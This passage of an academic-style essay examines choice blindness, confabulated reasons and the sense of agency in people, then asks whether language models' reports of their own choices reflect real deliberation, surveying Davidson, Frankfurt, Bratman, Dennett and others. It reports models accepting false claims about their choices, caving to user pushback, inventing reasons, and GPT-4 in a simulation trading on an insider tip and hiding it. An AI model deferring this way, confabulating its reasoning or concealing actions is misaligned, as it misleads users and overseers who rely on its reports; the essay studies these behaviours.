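Nine workers had also noticed the manipulation without objecting to any of their swaps. They described it in a questionnaire afterwards, much as Grassi and colleagues would predict. The classification is uncertain too, because the raters were language models (though Wu reports manual checks) and because two answers to the same question can share enough content for a justification to fit both.

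Many of the preferences were probably weak. The workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Someone who barely prefers one answer has little reason to object when the page shows the other.

### Telling models they chose the other answer

Wu also tested fifteen language models from eight providers, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on 200 pairs of answers. Each model chose an answer and gave its reasons. The next message treated the other answer as the model's choice (for example, "Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked the model to elaborate. In a control condition, the message had the same wording but named the answer the model had chosen.

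Nine models accepted the false statement about their earlier choice in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33% of trials. They did so more often when their first choice had gone against the dataset's label, which Wu treats as a sign of a weak preference. In one example from a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 chose Response B. Its stated reason was that B tried to move the discussion toward practical steps, while Response A was unhelpful and repetitive. When told that it had preferred A, it described A as focused and clear, and B as introducing a confusing tangent.

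A model may accept such a statement because it defers to users, rather than because it has lost track of its choice. In another condition, the message named the model's choice correctly but told it that the other answer was much better and to reconsider. The thirteen models with usable data gave way in a median of 91.4% of trials, although most of them had corrected the calm false statement almost every time.

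Wu then removed the reasons from each model's first turn, leaving only the label. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. It fell in one model, and six still rejected nearly every false statement. The abstract's description of blindness surging "from near-zero to over 50%" when the reasoning is missing fits DeepSeek-R1 but isn't typical, since eleven models showed no significant rise.

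### Reading or self-monitoring

The human workers had to rely on memory, because the answer they selected was no longer on the screen. The models still had their own first turn in the input. Even in the bare-label condition, a model only needed to find "Choice: B" a few lines earlier to reject the false statement, and any other model with the same transcript could have done so. A model could also compare the two answers again, reach the same preference, and correct the user. So the nine models' high rejection rates don't show that they monitored their own choices. The other models failed even though their choices were still in the input, unlike a person who can no longer see the photograph she picked.

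A closer parallel to the card trick would remove the true record of the model's choice. An experimenter could rewrite the model's first turn so that its label and reasons both favour the rejected answer, then ask the model whether it wrote that turn. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asks eight models this sort of question about earlier text that someone else may have written. It scores them on balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on altered and unaltered transcripts, so a model that always reports tampering scores 50%.

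But a model could pass this test by recognising its own style. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) compared how five models processed their own answers and one another's. Each model predicted the next token with more certainty on its own text, at least partly because it assigned higher probability to its own words. Models could also report explicitly that someone had inserted text, though they used a different mechanism. Similarly, a person can recognise her handwriting on a note she doesn't remember writing. Another reader might not recognise it, so she has some private knowledge, but only of how she usually writes, not of why she wrote this note.

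Rewriting the transcript can't distinguish style recognition from memory of a choice, because a model's activations on a given text are essentially the same whether the model generated it or someone pasted it in. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows that, for the same reason, a model told to choose an option secretly hasn't chosen one until something in its context settles the choice. A better experiment would keep the text fixed and change the activations. Experimenters could let the model choose, alter the internal state behind its preference at the point in the text where it chose, and then ask what it had preferred and why. If its answer followed the altered state, and an equally large but unrelated change had no such effect, the model would be using information that isn't in the transcript. If its answer stayed the same, it was probably relying on the transcript.

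Experimenters would also need to control for the effect of telling a model that a choice was its own. Kumaran and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found that a model tends to stick with an earlier answer it can see. When they attributed that answer to another model of similar size, this tendency largely disappeared. A model's defence of a choice can therefore depend on whether the prompt attributes that choice to it.

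In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) used a program that replaced the word "the" with an unrelated word whenever one of 19 models produced it, and the model continued from there. In every model, the tokens that followed became harder to predict on average. But fewer than 0.1% of the replies stated that a word had been substituted. Some gave another explanation for the word, such as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. After the program inserted "Rowboat" into an answer about the days of the week, one model wrote, "I meant to say 'That's all!' instead of 'Rowboat.' My mistake!"

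The model had made no such mistake, so this is a false claim of authorship as well as a false reason. But it was a sensible guess, since most odd words in a writer's own text are slips and nothing in the prompt suggested tampering. Cetoli also didn't test how the models processed odd words in somebody else's text, so the rise in unpredictability may only mean that the text had become strange, not that the models had detected interference with their output.

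### Whether invented reasons express real values

The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti argues that everyday confabulation is not simply a failure. Someone who gives an unfounded reason is wrong about what caused her choice, but the reason may still express something she values, and other people can discuss it with her. On this view, the woman who wrongly credits the training might still care a good deal about learning.

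This seems right about many of the swapped choices, but it doesn't make the reasons good evidence about those choices. One of Wu's workers, asked why an answer about Lucifer and the morning star was better, praised it for giving "specific and accurate information". The worker had selected the other answer, and the praised one wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The worker probably does value accuracy, but people who value accuracy could have picked either answer. DeepSeek-V3 likewise praised the usefulness of whichever answer it had supposedly preferred, so that standard didn't indicate which one it had picked.

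The participant who says he loves blondes is a harder case, because he had just turned one down. He may like blondes in general but have preferred the other woman for her smile. If so, his stated taste should predict his choices between other faces. A successful prediction still wouldn't prove that he had the taste beforehand, because explaining a swapped choice can change what people want. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people have shown a stronger preference for the swapped-in option seconds later. Wu cites experiments in which altered choices of faces carried over into later choices, and altered answers about politics shifted how people intended to vote. To find out whether a reason expressed an existing value or helped create one, experimenters would have to ask people about their values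 before the swap.

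## The sense of having decided

A participant who defends the wrong photograph is mistaken about which face he chose, but he is right that he chose one. People can be wrong about why they acted without being wrong about whether they acted, and vice versa. The shoppers who overlooked the position of the stockings were sure, correctly, that they had picked a pair themselves.

Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the experience or judgement that one caused an action. People rarely notice it. Someone who switches on a lamp doesn't normally wonder whether he did it, but he might if the lamp came on just before his finger reached the switch. The sense of agency differs from being an agent, because a person can act without it or have it about something that somebody else did.

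### Wegner's three cues

The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that people infer that they caused an action, much as Bem thought they infer their attitudes. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Wegner and Wheatley ask the reader to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day. You think a certain branch is about to move, and it does, and a little later this happens again. You would probably start to feel that you were moving the branch. Wegner and Wheatley think people are in the same position with their own arms and legs, since they think about what their limbs will do and then find that the limbs do it.

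According to their theory, the feeling depends on three cues. The thought must come shortly before the act (priority), fit the act (consistency), and be the act's only apparent cause (exclusivity). If the branch moved first, the thought would just be a perception of what had happened. You wouldn't take credit if you thought about the branch and something unrelated happened. The feeling would vanish if you saw someone shaking the tree.

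If people rely on these cues, they should sometimes fail to recognise their own actions. Wegner and Fuller tested this by having a confederate rest her fingers on those of participants, who had their fingers on "yes" and "no" keys. Participants heard easy questions and tried to answer for the confederate by sensing her muscle movements. The confederate heard no questions, but participants answered 87% correctly and gave her 37% of the credit for influencing the answers. Wegner and Wheatley offer a similar explanation of facilitated communication, in which a helper steadies the hand of someone with a communication disorder at a keyboard. The helpers sincerely believe the other person is communicating, although the words come from the helpers.

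### The I Spy experiment

Wegner and Wheatley also tried to produce the opposite error, in which people feel they did something they didn't do. Each of 51 students sat across a table from a confederate posing as another student. Both put their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse and together moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 small objects. After 30 seconds the student heard music through headphones, a signal to stop the cursor within a few seconds. The student then marked a line from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", and the researchers converted the mark to a score from 0 to 100.

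On most trials the confederate let the student stop the cursor. On four trials the confederate had secret instructions to stop it on a particular object, such as a swan. The student heard the object's name, supposedly as a distraction, 30, 5 or 1 seconds before the stop, or 1 second after it.

These forced stops scored an average of 52, compared with 56 for the stops the confederate left to the student. Shepherd (2015), in *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, reports that the forced stops averaged 44 when the word came 30 seconds before the stop and 60 when it came 5 seconds before. Scores were also higher at 1 second, but fell again when the word came after the stop. Wegner and Wheatley concluded that people can experience will "even when the person's thought cannot have created the action".

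The data are thin for such a striking conclusion. The confederate couldn't always force the stop, so each timing had only 27 to 40 valid responses, and only eight students had valid responses for all four timings. The effect of timing was statistically significant, but not by much ($F(1,47) = 5.00$, $p < .05$).

The scores are also hard to interpret. A score of 52 is in the middle of the scale, and the students rated the stops they were free to make hardly any higher, so they seem to have been unsure about nearly all the stops. Reimer (2020), in *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis*, attributes this to the joint task, in which two people pushed the same board and kept adjusting to each other. A student might have taken the question to be about how much her hand had contributed. If so, she may have misjudged the force of her own push without ever feeling that a thought had caused the movement.

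Wegner and Wheatley checked whether hearing a word drew the students toward the object. On free trials, the students stopped an average of 7.60 cm from an object they had heard named, compared with 7.83 cm when the word named something that wasn't in the picture. The difference wasn't significant, so the students probably didn't steer toward the swan on forced trials. But many said they had searched the picture for the objects they heard named. A student who had just found the swan might willingly go along with a push toward it, and then it would be partly true that she intended to stop there.

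Later researchers have mostly tested the idea with other tasks. In an experiment that Shepherd describes, Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman had participants watch themselves in a mirror while a hidden confederate's gloved arms moved where their own arms would normally be. Participants who heard an instruction matching each movement rated their control over the arms, and how much they had willed the movements, at 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who heard nothing rated them at 2.05. *Ageing and agency* (2017) found a larger difference in younger adults, whose average rating of control was 3.36 when the announcement matched the movement and 1.39 when it didn't. The effect was weaker in older adults. *Action prediction modulates self–other integration in joint action* lists many more conceptual replications, with tasks such as stopping a moving square.

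A thought that fits an action and comes at the right time seems to raise people's ratings of their own control. However, a rating of 3.00 is below the midpoint of the scale, and the participants knew that the arms belonged to someone else.

### When the decision seemed to happen

People may also infer when they decided. In the best-known experiments on this, the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it and to note the time on a clock when the urge appeared. They placed the urge about 200 milliseconds before the movement, but a pattern of brain activity called the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before it. Libet took this as a sign that the brain starts preparing to act before the person is aware of deciding.

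Schurger and colleagues proposed another interpretation, in which background brain activity drifts up and down and a movement starts when the activity crosses a threshold. Researchers who look back from each movement will always see a rise, but an identical rise at another time might not have led to a movement. On this view, the decision is the crossing of the threshold, which happens at about the time people report deciding.

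Both interpretations use the reported time as a rough guide to when people became aware of deciding. Banks and Isham (2009) tested this assumption in *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act*. They played a beep 5 to 60 milliseconds after people acted, to make the movement seem later than it was. The later the beep, the later people said they had decided. At every delay except the shortest, people placed the decision after their muscles had started to move. Because the beep came after the action, it can't have changed when people decided, so it must have changed their estimate.

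In a second experiment, people watched their own hand on video. When the video lagged by 120 milliseconds, they reported deciding 44 milliseconds later than they did without the lag. Banks and Isham conclude that people largely infer when they decided from when they appear to act. The shift was only about a third of the lag, so people must also have used something other than the video, perhaps the feel of the moving hand. These errors are hundredths of a second, and they don't suggest that the woman with two job offers could be wrong by a week about when she made up her mind. But they matter for Libet's argument, which depends on a gap of about 350 milliseconds between the brain signal and the reported urge.

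Bear and Bloom (2016), in *A Simple Task Uncovers a Postdictive Illusion of Choice*, tested whether an event could influence a choice that people believed they had already made. Participants saw five white circles and silently guessed which one would turn red. After a delay of between 50 and 1,000 milliseconds, a random circle turned red. Participants then reported whether they had chosen that circle, chosen another, or not had time to choose. If they had chosen beforehand, they should have picked the red circle 20% of the time, but they claimed to have picked it more often. The excess was greatest at delays of about 250 milliseconds or less. It also appeared in a version with two options, where chance was 50%.

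Lying is an unlikely explanation, because participants who just wanted to seem right could have lied at long delays too. Another possibility is that people said they hadn't had time more often when their circle lost, which would have left too many wins among the remaining trials. *The postdictive effect of choice reflects the modulation of attention on choice* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence against this. In that study, two white circles changed colour at once, one of them to red. The 25 participants could still say that they hadn't had time, and did so on 37.9% of trials at the shortest delay, but the effect almost disappeared. It came back when a pair of bars drew attention to the red circle.

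Shen and colleagues therefore think that in the original experiment the sudden colour change caught people's attention while they were still choosing and swayed their choice. If that's right, the participants did choose the red circle and were wrong only about the order of events. Bear and Bloom also considered the possibility that people had chosen a different circle, but hadn't fully stored the choice in memory before the colour change altered it. That would be a worse error, because they would be wrong about what they chose. Mizuhara, Muto and Nittono (2019), in *A reexamination of postdiction within a free-choice task*, found a similar effect at delays of 25 to 50 milliseconds, but not at 17. Bear acknowledges in Neuroscience News' *You May Have Already Decided to Read This Article* that it is unknown whether the effect extends to slower, everyday choices.

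### Predicting the results of a movement

The main rival to Wegner's account is the comparator model, which is based on how the brain controls movement. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* sets out the steps. When someone reaches for a cup, her brain represents where the hand should end up and sends a command to the muscles. As the hand moves, the brain uses feedback from the eyes and joints to compare the hand's position with the goal and correct any error. Waiting for feedback would make the corrections slow, so the brain also predicts what the movement will look and feel like. The movement feels like her own if the feedback matches the prediction. Otherwise, she may feel that something else caused it.

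*Non-hierarchical Influence of Visual Form, Touch, and Position Cues* describes a test by Blakemore and colleagues in which people tickled themselves using a machine that delayed the touch. The delay disrupted their predictions of the touch, and it felt as if someone else had produced it.

Neither theory explains everything. The people watching a stranger's arms in the mirror weren't moving their own, so they had no command to base a prediction on, yet hearing the instructions raised their ratings. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* (2026) argues that inference after the event can't easily explain why sensations that people produce themselves feel weaker than the same sensations from outside.

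Many researchers now combine the two. On the view Shepherd favours, the brain weighs several cues, including intentions, expectations, motor commands, error signals and what the person sees, to reach the most accurate verdict it can. This would explain the I Spy results. Two people were pushing the same board, so a student could learn little from the feel of the movement, and a word in her headphones might have influenced her more than usual. The people at the mirror could feel that their arms were hanging still, which may be why their ratings stayed low.

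### Why these errors don't make intention powerless

Wegner and Wheatley conclude that the real causes of human action are unconscious, and that people are under an illusion when they believe their conscious thoughts cause their actions. This is a much stronger claim than that people sometimes misjudge whether they caused an action. They allow, however, that the feeling of will probably matches the real causes some of the time.

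The experiment can't support the stronger claim that conscious intentions never cause actions. On the forced trials, the confederate stopped the cursor and the student felt partly responsible, so the feeling can occur when the person's intention had no effect. But this doesn't show what stopped the cursor on the free trials. As Shepherd points out, visual illusions don't show that people never see what is in front of them. To support the stronger claim, researchers would need to change people's intentions while keeping everything else the same, and find that their actions didn't change.

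Wegner and Wheatley also argue that an unconscious process could always be causing both the thought and the act. That possibility isn't evidence that it happens. Walter (2014), in *Willusionism, epiphenomenalism, and the feeling of conscious will*, reviews the case that conscious will has no effects and finds no empirical evidence that free will is an illusion. Even if an unconscious process does cause the thought, the thought may still cause the act.

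The feeling of having acted is better evidence in some situations than in others. In the I Spy experiment, the average score was nearly the same whether the student or the confederate made the stop, so it was almost useless for telling who had made it. Outside the laboratory, people can usually tell when someone else lifts their arm, so they rarely feel they have acted when they haven't. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* notes that in healthy people the sense of agency normally accompanies voluntary movement. Separating the two takes something like direct stimulation of a patient's brain during surgery. Stimulating some areas produces movements that patients regard as their own, while stimulating the primary motor cortex can make a movement feel imposed from outside.

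### Inserting a word into a model's answer

A language model gets no feedback from muscles, but its activations before a word might indicate whether it was about to produce that word. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models use this information to judge whether a word was their own. He showed a model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. He then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident.

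The models usually said, correctly, that the response "bread" was an accident. As in Wu's experiment, they could have inferred this from the transcript, since the word was a strange response to a sentence about something else.

Lindsey then kept the text the same and changed the activations. To make a vector for "bread", he recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He injected this vector while the model processed the sentence, before the inserted word. Claude Opus 4.1 now disowned the word less often. In the two examples that Lindsey gives, it says that it meant the word and makes up a reason why the word came to mind. In one of them it then recognises that the reason is bizarre and backs away from it. (Lindsey didn't count such retreats as disowning the word, so the results somewhat overstate how often the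 model fully accepted it.)

He repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and included two controls. Injecting the vector for an unrelated word didn't have the same effect, so the model wasn't just reacting to a disturbance. Injecting the right vector later, while the model processed the question about whether it had meant the word, didn't have the same effect either. The effect therefore depended on a concept that fitted the word and came before it, which resembles Wegner's consistency and priority. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed it most strongly, and many other Claude models showed it to a lesser degree.

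Since the transcript was the same with and without the vector, the model must have used something that an outside reader couldn't see, though it's less clear what. Lindsey describes two ways a model could judge whether a word was its own. It could reread the text and work out again what it would have said, or it could consult the prediction it formed at the time, which he calls an intention. It could also use a method in between. The injection seems to rule out the pure form of the first method, because the text never changed.

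But Lindsey injected the vector at the sentence, which may have made the sentence seem related to bread. The model could then have judged "bread" to be a natural reply without consulting any plan to say it. Lindsey checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the injection had overwritten it, but a model could copy a sentence perfectly and still associate it with bread. Similarly, hearing "swan" through headphones is not the same as intending to stop on the swan.

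Experimenters could separate these explanations by injecting the same vector, presenting "bread" as another speaker's answer, and asking the model whether that speaker had meant to say it. If the injection increased "yes" answers as much as it does when the reply is the model's own, the model would be judging how well the word fits the sentence, regardless of who said it.

A model that does consult its earlier prediction could still be wrong about authorship, even when nobody has interfered. If the software happened to draw a very unlikely word, the model might call it an accident, although the software drew it from the model's own distribution as usual. Whether that would be a mistake depends on whether a random draw from the model's probabilities counts as its own choice.

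## What makes something an agent

Whether a random draw could be a model's own choice depends partly on whether the model makes choices at all. Philosophers use "agent" for something that acts, as opposed to something that things merely happen to. Nobody needs to hear the woman with two job offers explain herself before taking her to be an agent. With a language model, the explanation is often the most striking sign of agency a user has, and it invites this argument:

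1. The system reports that it deliberated.
2. Deliberating is what normally causes such reports.
3. Deliberating among reasons is enough for agency.
4. So the system is probably an agent.

### Problems with the premises

Premise 1 assumes that the words are a report and that whatever produced them is also what would have deliberated. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* describes a device that tosses two coins to complete a statement about insider trading. One coin fills in whether it "will" or "will not" trade, and the other whether it will admit this. A quarter of the time, the completed statement is that it will trade and won't admit it, but nothing in the device selects concealment for its effect on anyone. A similar device could print "I weighed the rent against the commute" without weighing anything. In the example of the flat, the weighing took place in the ranking program,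 outside the model that produces the word "I".

Premise 2 is roughly true of people. When people say they deliberated, they usually did so to some extent, even if they misdescribe it, as the shoppers did with the stockings. But models can learn the same sentences from their training text, so extending the premise to them requires separate evidence that their reports depend on deliberation.

In premise 3, "deliberating among reasons" can mean two things. It might only mean that considerations for and against the options affect which one the system selects. A satnav does this when it weighs tolls against travel time, and few people would call it an agent for that reason. Or it might mean weighing things that matter to the deliberator. Premise 3 is then much more plausible, but premise 2 is harder to support, because it now requires that the model cared about something, not just that the rent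 affected its answer and its report.

The argument equivocates if it uses the weaker meaning in premise 2 and the stronger one in premise 3. Better experiments on how rent affects the output wouldn't fix this. We need an account of agency to say how much more is required than the weighing a satnav does, and philosophers have proposed several.

### Reasons that cause actions

Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) is the classic statement of the view that someone acts for a reason when the reason causes the act. For Davidson, a reason combines a "pro attitude", such as wanting something, with a belief that the action will serve it. A man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes the switch will do it. He also unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action under several descriptions. The man's reason explains why he turned on the light,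 but doesn't make alerting the prowler intentional.

A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without acting for that reason. A man might want to lose weight and believe that exercise would help, yet exercise only because he enjoys the company at the gym. Davidson argues that causation is the difference between "he exercised *and* he wanted to lose weight" and "he exercised *because* he wanted to lose weight." The woman who joined the smaller firm for her friend's sake also had a reason to join it for the training, but she didn't act on that reason.

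Davidson later described a hard case for his own view. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows he could be if he loosened his grip. This thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His want and belief caused exactly what they gave him a reason to do, but he didn't let go intentionally. For an action to be intentional, the reason has to cause it in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is.

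The same problem affects the test of deleting the sentence about where the user works. If the recommendation changes, the sentence made a difference, but perhaps only because it contained the word "centre", which also appeared in the station flat's listing. In that case, the sentence influenced the choice without the commute being the reason for it. To rule this out, experimenters could reword the sentence, or keep the wording and move the station.

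On Davidson's view, a self-report can be direct evidence of acting for a reason, because "I chose it because of the commute" states the condition he requires. The report is good evidence only if it is grounded. It doesn't need to mention deliberation, since Davidson points out that someone may intend to build a squirrel house without having deliberated about it or decided to do it.

### Guiding what one does

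Harry Frankfurt rejected the causal approach in *The problem of action* (1988), an essay first published in 1978. He accepts that actions have causes, but argues that a movement is an action because the agent guides it while it is happening, not because it has a particular kind of causal history. He gives the example of a driver who lets his car coast downhill. If the driver is happy with its speed and direction, he may never touch the controls, but the car is still under his guidance because he is ready and able to intervene.

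Di Nucci uses this idea against Davidson in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*. Because the climber lost control of his hands, he seems not to have acted, which suggests that people look for control when they judge whether something is an action. Di Nucci concedes that this doesn't refute causal theories, since their defenders may find a way to explain control in terms of causes.

Frankfurt also argues from spiders. A spider is doing something when it scuttles across its web, but not when someone drags it across. *Mind and Reality Lecture 11*, a set of philosophy lecture notes, begins its reconstruction of the argument with the premise that the contrast between acting and being moved is the same in spiders as in people. Spiders don't deliberate or form intentions, so intentions can't explain the contrast in spiders, and therefore can't explain it in people either.

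*Mind and Reality Lecture 12* suggests challenging the claim that the two contrasts are the same, since human action might involve something extra. It also questions whether spiders lack intentions. Some jumping spiders take long detours to reach prey, losing sight of it on the way, which looks a little like planning.

The hard case for Frankfurt is guidance that comes from outside the agent. If a man is strapped to an exercise bike with a motor that turns the pedals, the machine guides his legs without his doing anything. So the guidance has to belong to the agent, and explaining when it does comes close to answering the original question about agency.

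A report of deliberation provides almost no evidence that something is an agent, because it describes what came before the action. A better test is to interfere while the action is under way. For example, if a model is using software tools, an experimenter can make a command fail and see whether the model's next steps compensate.

### Caring about one's own desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (reprinted in Watson's 1982 collection *Free Will*), Frankfurt set a higher bar for being a person than for being an agent. People have desires about their desires, and they can want a certain desire to be the one that moves them to act. Frankfurt calls wanting this a second-order volition, and he calls an agent that has no second-order volitions a "wanton."

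Frankfurt compares two drug addicts, both of whom always give in. One hates his craving and wants his desire to abstain to win. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has never considered which desire he would like to win. He may still deliberate, for example about how to get hold of the drug. Frankfurt says that a wanton can have rational faculties of a high order, and that some animals seem to deliberate. So deliberation doesn't make the second addict a person, though he is an agent.

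Watson objects that a second-order desire is just another desire and has no special authority unless the person identifies with it. The citizens of *Brave New World* might have effective second-order volitions because somebody conditioned them to. A model's report that it wants to be moved by honesty raises the same difficulty, since its developers may have trained it to produce that report, or even to have a state that fits it.

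An addict's statement that he doesn't want his craving to determine what he does is direct evidence of a second-order volition, but his report that he compared two dealers' prices is not, because a wanton, who has no second-order volitions, could truthfully say the same.

### Plans that constrain later conduct

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) focuses on what happens after a decision. A woman who has accepted a job stops reading job advertisements, works out how to get to the office, turns down commitments that would clash with the job, and doesn't reconsider her decision every morning. Bratman thinks that intentions are parts of larger plans, and that a person who intends to do something needs to work out how to do it, rules out incompatible options, and tends not to reconsider unless something relevant changes.

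Bratman describes someone who catches a ball that another person unexpectedly throws to him. He seems to catch it intentionally, but he had no plan to do so. Planning therefore looks like a sophisticated form of agency that people have in addition to simpler forms, and something could lack it and still be an agent.

For Bratman, a report of deliberation is indirect evidence. If a system says "I've decided to fix the parser first," that implies something about what it will do next. An observer can check whether it drops options that conflict with the decision, keeps going when someone mentions an attractive alternative, and reconsiders when new information makes the plan pointless.

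If the model passes, its report may have created the plan rather than described one that already existed. The report can guide what the model writes next, much as a shopping list guides a shopper who no longer remembers writing it. Bratman's account can allow this, because it depends on how the plan works afterwards. But the model's later conduct is then weak evidence of whether it had weighed anything before it announced the decision.

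### Beliefs and desires as tools of prediction

Daniel Dennett asks when it is useful to treat something as an agent. An observer can predict a chess computer's moves from its physics or its program, but both methods are laborious. It is usually easier to assume that the computer wants to win, knows the position, and will make a sensible move, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. If the stance reliably predicts a wide range of behaviour that would be hard to predict otherwise, he thinks there is no further question about whether the system really has beliefs and desires. A lectern doesn't meet this condition, because assuming that it wants to stay where it is predicts nothing that people didn't already expect.

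In 1981, Ned Block described a hard case, a hypothetical machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up what to say. It would seem as thoughtful as a person, and the intentional stance would predict its behaviour very well, although it never works anything out. Dennett's defenders can answer that no such machine could exist, because the list would be too long to store. But the example shows why many philosophers think the inner process matters as well as the behaviour.

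On Dennett's view, a self-report is more behaviour to interpret, so it is indirect evidence. If a model says it cares about low rent and then recommends cheap flats, attributing that preference to it helps predict its behaviour. If it keeps recommending expensive ones, an observer would do better to ignore what it says.

### Minimal agency

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde start from very simple systems and propose three conditions for agency. The system must be distinct from its surroundings (individuality), be a source of activity in its exchanges with them (interactional asymmetry), and regulate that activity by its own norms (normativity). They define an agent as a self-maintaining organisation that adapts its interaction with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. They don't restrict agency to living things, and they argue that even a protocell,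 a simplified forerunner of a living cell, can qualify.

A hunger striker is a difficult case because she is plainly an agent, but her action threatens her survival. A defender of the test could reply that she is maintaining something other than her metabolism, such as a political identity or a way of life, but this makes it less clear what would fail the test.

*Transforming Agency* (2024), which Barandiaran wrote with Almendros, applies the three conditions to language models and concludes that the models "fall decisively short". They depend on people to keep them running, get their standards from training objectives that others chose, and are largely reactive. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that a model gains some asymmetry when it writes text that guides its next steps, and more when developers connect it to tools, but they think it still doesn't meet the other two conditions.

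*Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) accepts this conclusion but points out that it is awkward, because millions of people spend their days treating these systems as conversation partners or co-workers.

*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) objects to accounts that take human agency as the standard, because they exclude most animals as well as machines. The objection is fair against anyone who treats Frankfurt's conditions for being a person as conditions for being an agent, but it doesn't apply to a definition that a protocell can meet.

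Making a self-report does not help a system meet these conditions. A protocell can meet them without reporting anything, while a model that describes its deliberations at length could still meet none of them.

| Account | What it looks for | Hard case | What a self-report contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | A reason that causes the act in the right way | The unnerved climber | Direct evidence, if grounded |
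| Frankfurt on guidance | Readiness to correct the action as it happens | The motorised exercise bike | Almost none |
| Frankfurt on persons | Wanting a particular desire to win | Conditioned citizens | Direct evidence if it concerns the desires themselves; otherwise none |
| Bratman | Plans that constrain later conduct | The spontaneous catch | Indirect evidence, which later conduct can check |
| Dennett | Behaviour that beliefs and desires predict well | Block's look-up machine | Indirect evidence, as more behaviour |
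| Barandiaran and colleagues | Self-maintenance under the system's own norms | The hunger striker | None |

Some recent work on AI assesses agency along several dimensions rather than with a single test. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Leonard Dung profiles each system by how goal-directed and autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it can plan, and whether it acts for reasons. A report of deliberation would bear mainly on planning and acting for reasons, and very little on autonomy.

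In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, Patrick Butlin argues that systems that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. He also argues that those which search ahead, using a model of their environment to compare the outcomes of different actions, can in some sense act for reasons. Researchers can establish that a system searches ahead by studying how it works, without relying on the system's own report.

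### Whose agency "I" would report

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to repair a program, and it writes, "I decided to rewrite the parser, because all the errors start there." If this is true of something, there are at least three candidates for what it is true of:

- The network is the trained model itself. The same network can serve thousands of conversations at once, and normally doesn't change during any of them.
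- The assistant character is the helpful figure whose words the network produces, with a name, a manner and apparent aims.
- The whole system also includes tools, stored memory and what *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the harness, the code that calls the model repeatedly, runs its commands and feeds back the results.

An engineer could separate these candidates. If the system keeps its plan in a memory file, deleting the file might destroy the plan without changing the network. Replacing the network with another company's model might leave the plan intact, and the new model could continue it. The plan in Bratman's sense would then belong to the whole system. So would guidance, if errors reach the network only because the harness runs the tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effects and adapts, which also fits the whole system better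 than the network alone.

Going by the wording, the character is the obvious candidate for the agent. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed this idea in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). A model that has learned to continue human writing can produce the lines of many different characters. They suggest thinking of it as holding a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, which narrows as the conversation goes on. On this view, if the assistant says it is afraid of being switched off, the model is playing a character who would say so and need not have any fear itself.

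In an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 played an investment manager in a simulation, traded on an insider tip and hid this from its manager. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* argues that the prompt supplied the role and the pressure to perform, so the character's objective is not necessarily the model's own. Similarly, a person reading from a misleading script deceives his listeners but didn't devise the deception.

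Where an objective comes from doesn't by itself determine whether something is an agent. Fund managers get their objectives from employers and still decide how to meet them. Someone who only reads from a script has no influence over what it says, but GPT-4 had to work out what an investment manager in that position would do.

It is also difficult to dismiss reports of deliberation as role-play. An actor can play a chess champion without being good at chess if somebody else has written the moves, but to win real games in character, he must actually play well. Similarly, a network that produces a character who chooses sensibly between flats has to process the rents and commutes somewhere. The weighing can be real even if the character is fictional, at least in the sense that a satnav weighs routes.

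Another objection is that role-play normally involves a player with beliefs and aims of their own. If the network has none, the comparison with an actor is misleading, and if it has some, we still have to find out what they are. David Chalmers has suggested that a heavily trained assistant may be realising its character rather than pretending to be it. This is more plausible the more stable the character is. Šekrst found that at least one small model's answers about being conscious changed with the prompt, which is evidence against stability in that model. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), considered whether language models have robust dispositions to act and found the evidence inconclusive.

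Shanahan and colleagues don't think role-play makes a system harmless. If a system playing a character sends a threatening email through a real account, the email is real and the whole system has acted on the world, whether or not the character has feelings.

If we include the whole system, we also have to decide where it ends. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that connecting several models and giving them roles doesn't produce the kind of agency that involves commitment and accountability, because people designed the rules the models use to coordinate. It warns that calling autonomous weapons agents can hide the people who authorised them. That is a good reason to keep track of those people, but it isn't evidence about whether the weapon is an agent, since a dog's owner can be responsible for a bite even though the dog acted on its own.

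### Agents that report badly or not at all

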